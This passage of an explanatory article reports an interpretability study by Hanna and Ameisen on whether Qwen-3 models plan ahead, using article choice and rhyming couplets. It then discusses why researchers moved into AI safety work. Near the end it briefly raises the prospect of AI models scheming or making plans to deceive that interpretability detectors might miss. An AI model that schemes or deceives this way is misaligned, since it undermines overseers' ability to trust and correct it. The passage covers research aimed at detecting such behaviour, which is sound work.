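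Most of the experiments used five openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The simplest task was to complete a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before it produces the noun. Of the 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 needed "a" and 105 needed "an". A model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored "a" and "an" separately.

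All five models chose "a" correctly in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest never chose it. A similar task used 360 sentences about animals, such as one in which four of five dogs left. The smaller models often subtracted correctly but didn't use the answer in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog". A third task, on the Spanish articles "el" and "la", gave less clear results.

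Using circuit-tracer, Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an", and that these fed into other features that made "an" more likely. When the researchers switched off the accountant-type features, the models did worse on examples that needed "an". On those the models had originally got wrong, multiplying the features by five greatly improved performance, while boosting random features didn't help. The interventions made almost no difference on examples that needed "a", presumably because the models default to "a".

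The feature for "accountant" seems to push up "an" largely through the intermediate features for articles, rather than directly. To check this, the researchers boosted the same features while holding all the others constant. The benefit disappeared, since this harmed the models' performance about as often as it helped.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" is just starting to spell it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose "is" before "1 dog", where this explanation is much less plausible. That seems reasonable, but both tasks still involve preparing for a word only a step or two away.

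### The couplets

Poetry is a better test of long-range planning, because the rhyme comes at the end of a line and the poet has to lead up to it. Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" affected both the rhyme and the words before it.

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics and had them write a rhyming second line. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted. The circuits suggest that it usually started the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyming sound.

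The researchers then tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features do control how the line ends.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines written before and after this intervention, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the line written after the intervention had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce the rhyme when completing that line. It was about equally likely to do so in either case, so there was little sign of backward planning.

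The researchers found some hints of shorter plans. A feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features like this in 100 simple stories, the models often produced the corresponding word. The larger models sometimes led up to it with a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream", but few outputs contained the word, made sense and prepared for it. The effect also depended on how much the researchers strengthened the features, and only a small minority of couplets involved such features.

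Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves as models grow, but is still at an early stage in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They suggest that the usual way of training does little to encourage planning, because the model predicts each word from the correct preceding text, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. If it fails to predict "an", it still receives "an" and can go on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning.

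We can't infer much from these results about the most capable systems of 2026, which are far larger and which developers train partly with reinforcement learning. The results also don't show that a model that picks the right article will go on to scheme. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning for articles and planning for rhymes rely on different mechanisms, so a detector for one might miss the other and would be even less likely to catch a plan to deceive. They suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suspicious recommendation, and tracing its causes backwards, but few people have tried this.

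Other researchers have taken up the question. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) is about locating latent planning with simpler interventions, and *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) stress-tests on open models the claims about poetry that began with a closed model at Anthropic. An earlier version of the stress test went to a special track on the reliability of interpretability results at BlackboxNLP, the language researchers' own workshop.

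### Did the questions change?

Hanna's framing changed more than his questions did. In April 2024 he announced that he would use his OpenAI grant to study how the abilities of larger models differ from those of smaller ones, and the planning study does this. He had also used features to explain how models process sentences before he joined Anthropic. The tasks are similar to those in earlier work too. Choosing between "is" and "are" involves the same kind of grammar that the networks handled in the 2018 Amsterdam study, which Hanna and Ameisen cite.

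The concern with scheming is a clearer change. Hanna's research proposal, written during the fellowship, did not describe planning as a danger, but the planning paper begins and ends with that risk. Hanna made this argument publicly by putting his name to the paper. However, he had a co-author at Anthropic, and there is no way to tell which of them wanted the paper framed this way.

His next publication looks like a return to linguistics. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) starts from the fact that models write fluent, grammatical text but are worse at reasoning and at recalling facts consistently. Neuroscience suggests that a system good at both kinds of task might use separate mechanisms for them. The researchers found signs that different grammatical tasks share some mechanisms, and Hanna says in his proposal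 that models may implement these abilities differently from the human brain.

However, the dates make this weak evidence of a return. The article came out in June 2026, but Hanna had already given a talk on the subject in Haifa in February 2025, a month before he went to Berkeley. He seems to have pursued both kinds of question at once, as he had for years. In late 2024 he spoke about ambiguous sentences to the language researchers in Groningen, and a month later he spoke at the Dutch AI Safety Retreat.

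Sarti moved to another university rather than to industry, but his research questions have changed more than Hanna's. InDeep reports that he received his doctorate cum laude for work on machine translation. He has since turned to frontier models and the danger of deceptive AI agents, though he still wants to trace a model's decisions back to parts of its input.

Dooms was already working on interpretability in Antwerp before his summer at MATS, which changed his research questions little. Jumelet moved from Amsterdam to Groningen and remained among the Dutch language researchers.

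There are too few cases to tell whether moving to a company generally changes what people study. But Hanna's and Sarti's careers show that researchers can take up safety questions without joining a company, and that those who do join one can keep working on linguistics.

### Why might researchers move?

None of the four appears to have explained in public why he moved. Hanna gave no reasons in his announcements, and Sarti has explained why he cares about safety but not why he went to Boston. Any account of their motives therefore has to rely on circumstantial evidence.

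Higher pay is the obvious explanation for a permanent move to industry. Anthropic advertised an interpretability-related job in San Francisco with a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000, many times what a Dutch doctoral candidate earns. That range was for staff and does not show what Hanna received as a fellow. Pay also does not explain well why Sarti chose a postdoctoral position, unless he had no better-paid offer, which is not publicly known.

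Ameisen says in Latent Space's podcast *The Utility of Interpretability* that people can do interpretability research without much computing power, sometimes on an ordinary laptop. The planning experiments partly support his claim, since they take about a day on one very powerful graphics processor, which many universities could manage.

Training the transcoders takes substantial resources, because each one can learn from billions of tokens and a model needs one for every layer. Hanna wrote in his proposal that cost and technical difficulty would make it hard for most researchers to train the closely related sparse autoencoders, even for small models. A fellow at a well-funded laboratory could build tools that would have been hard to build in Amsterdam. He and his colleagues gave the transcoders away, so other researchers now have one less reason to join such a laboratory.

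Hanna probably benefited more from access to people than from access to secret models. He wanted to use a method that had no public code, and the researchers who had developed it were available to supervise him. His two papers from the fellowship use only models that anyone can download, though he may have seen others that he couldn't write about.

Scientific interest fits Hanna's record well, since he was already working on feature circuits and the fellowship let him continue. Ameisen, who isn't from the Dutch or Belgian groups, gives a similar reason for moving to interpretability within Anthropic, where he used to adapt models for customers. He says he had long followed the field because its papers were fascinating and often beautiful, and that he became keener to understand the models as they got better. His account shows that people at a safety-minded company can have ordinary scientific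 motives.

Hanna's record is also consistent with concern about risk. Before he went to Anthropic, he had taken part in Redwood's programme, accepted a grant from OpenAI for work on controlling advanced AI, and spoken at a safety retreat. But safety organisations were among the main funders of circuits research, so a doctoral candidate motivated only by an interest in circuits might have done the same. In October 2025 he received a Google PhD Fellowship in language processing, which is hard to read as a sign of worry about catastrophe.

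The evidence suggests that Anthropic did not turn Hanna from a linguist into a safety researcher, because he had already been working with safety organisations for two years by then. It also suggests that he did not need the company's private models for the work he published. It doesn't show whether curiosity or concern about risk motivated him, as either would have led him to the same fellowship and much the same research. He could easily have had both motives, and the chance to work with Ameisen and Lindsey may have satisfied either one.

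Jelle Zuidema complained in 2023 that companies were hiring researchers away from subjects with little commercial value. Hanna's case fits this only partly, since he kept his place in Amsterdam and later published on grammar again. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all supported him during his doctorate at a public university. Companies can evidently influence what academics work on without hiring them permanently, and a count of people who leave for industry would miss this.
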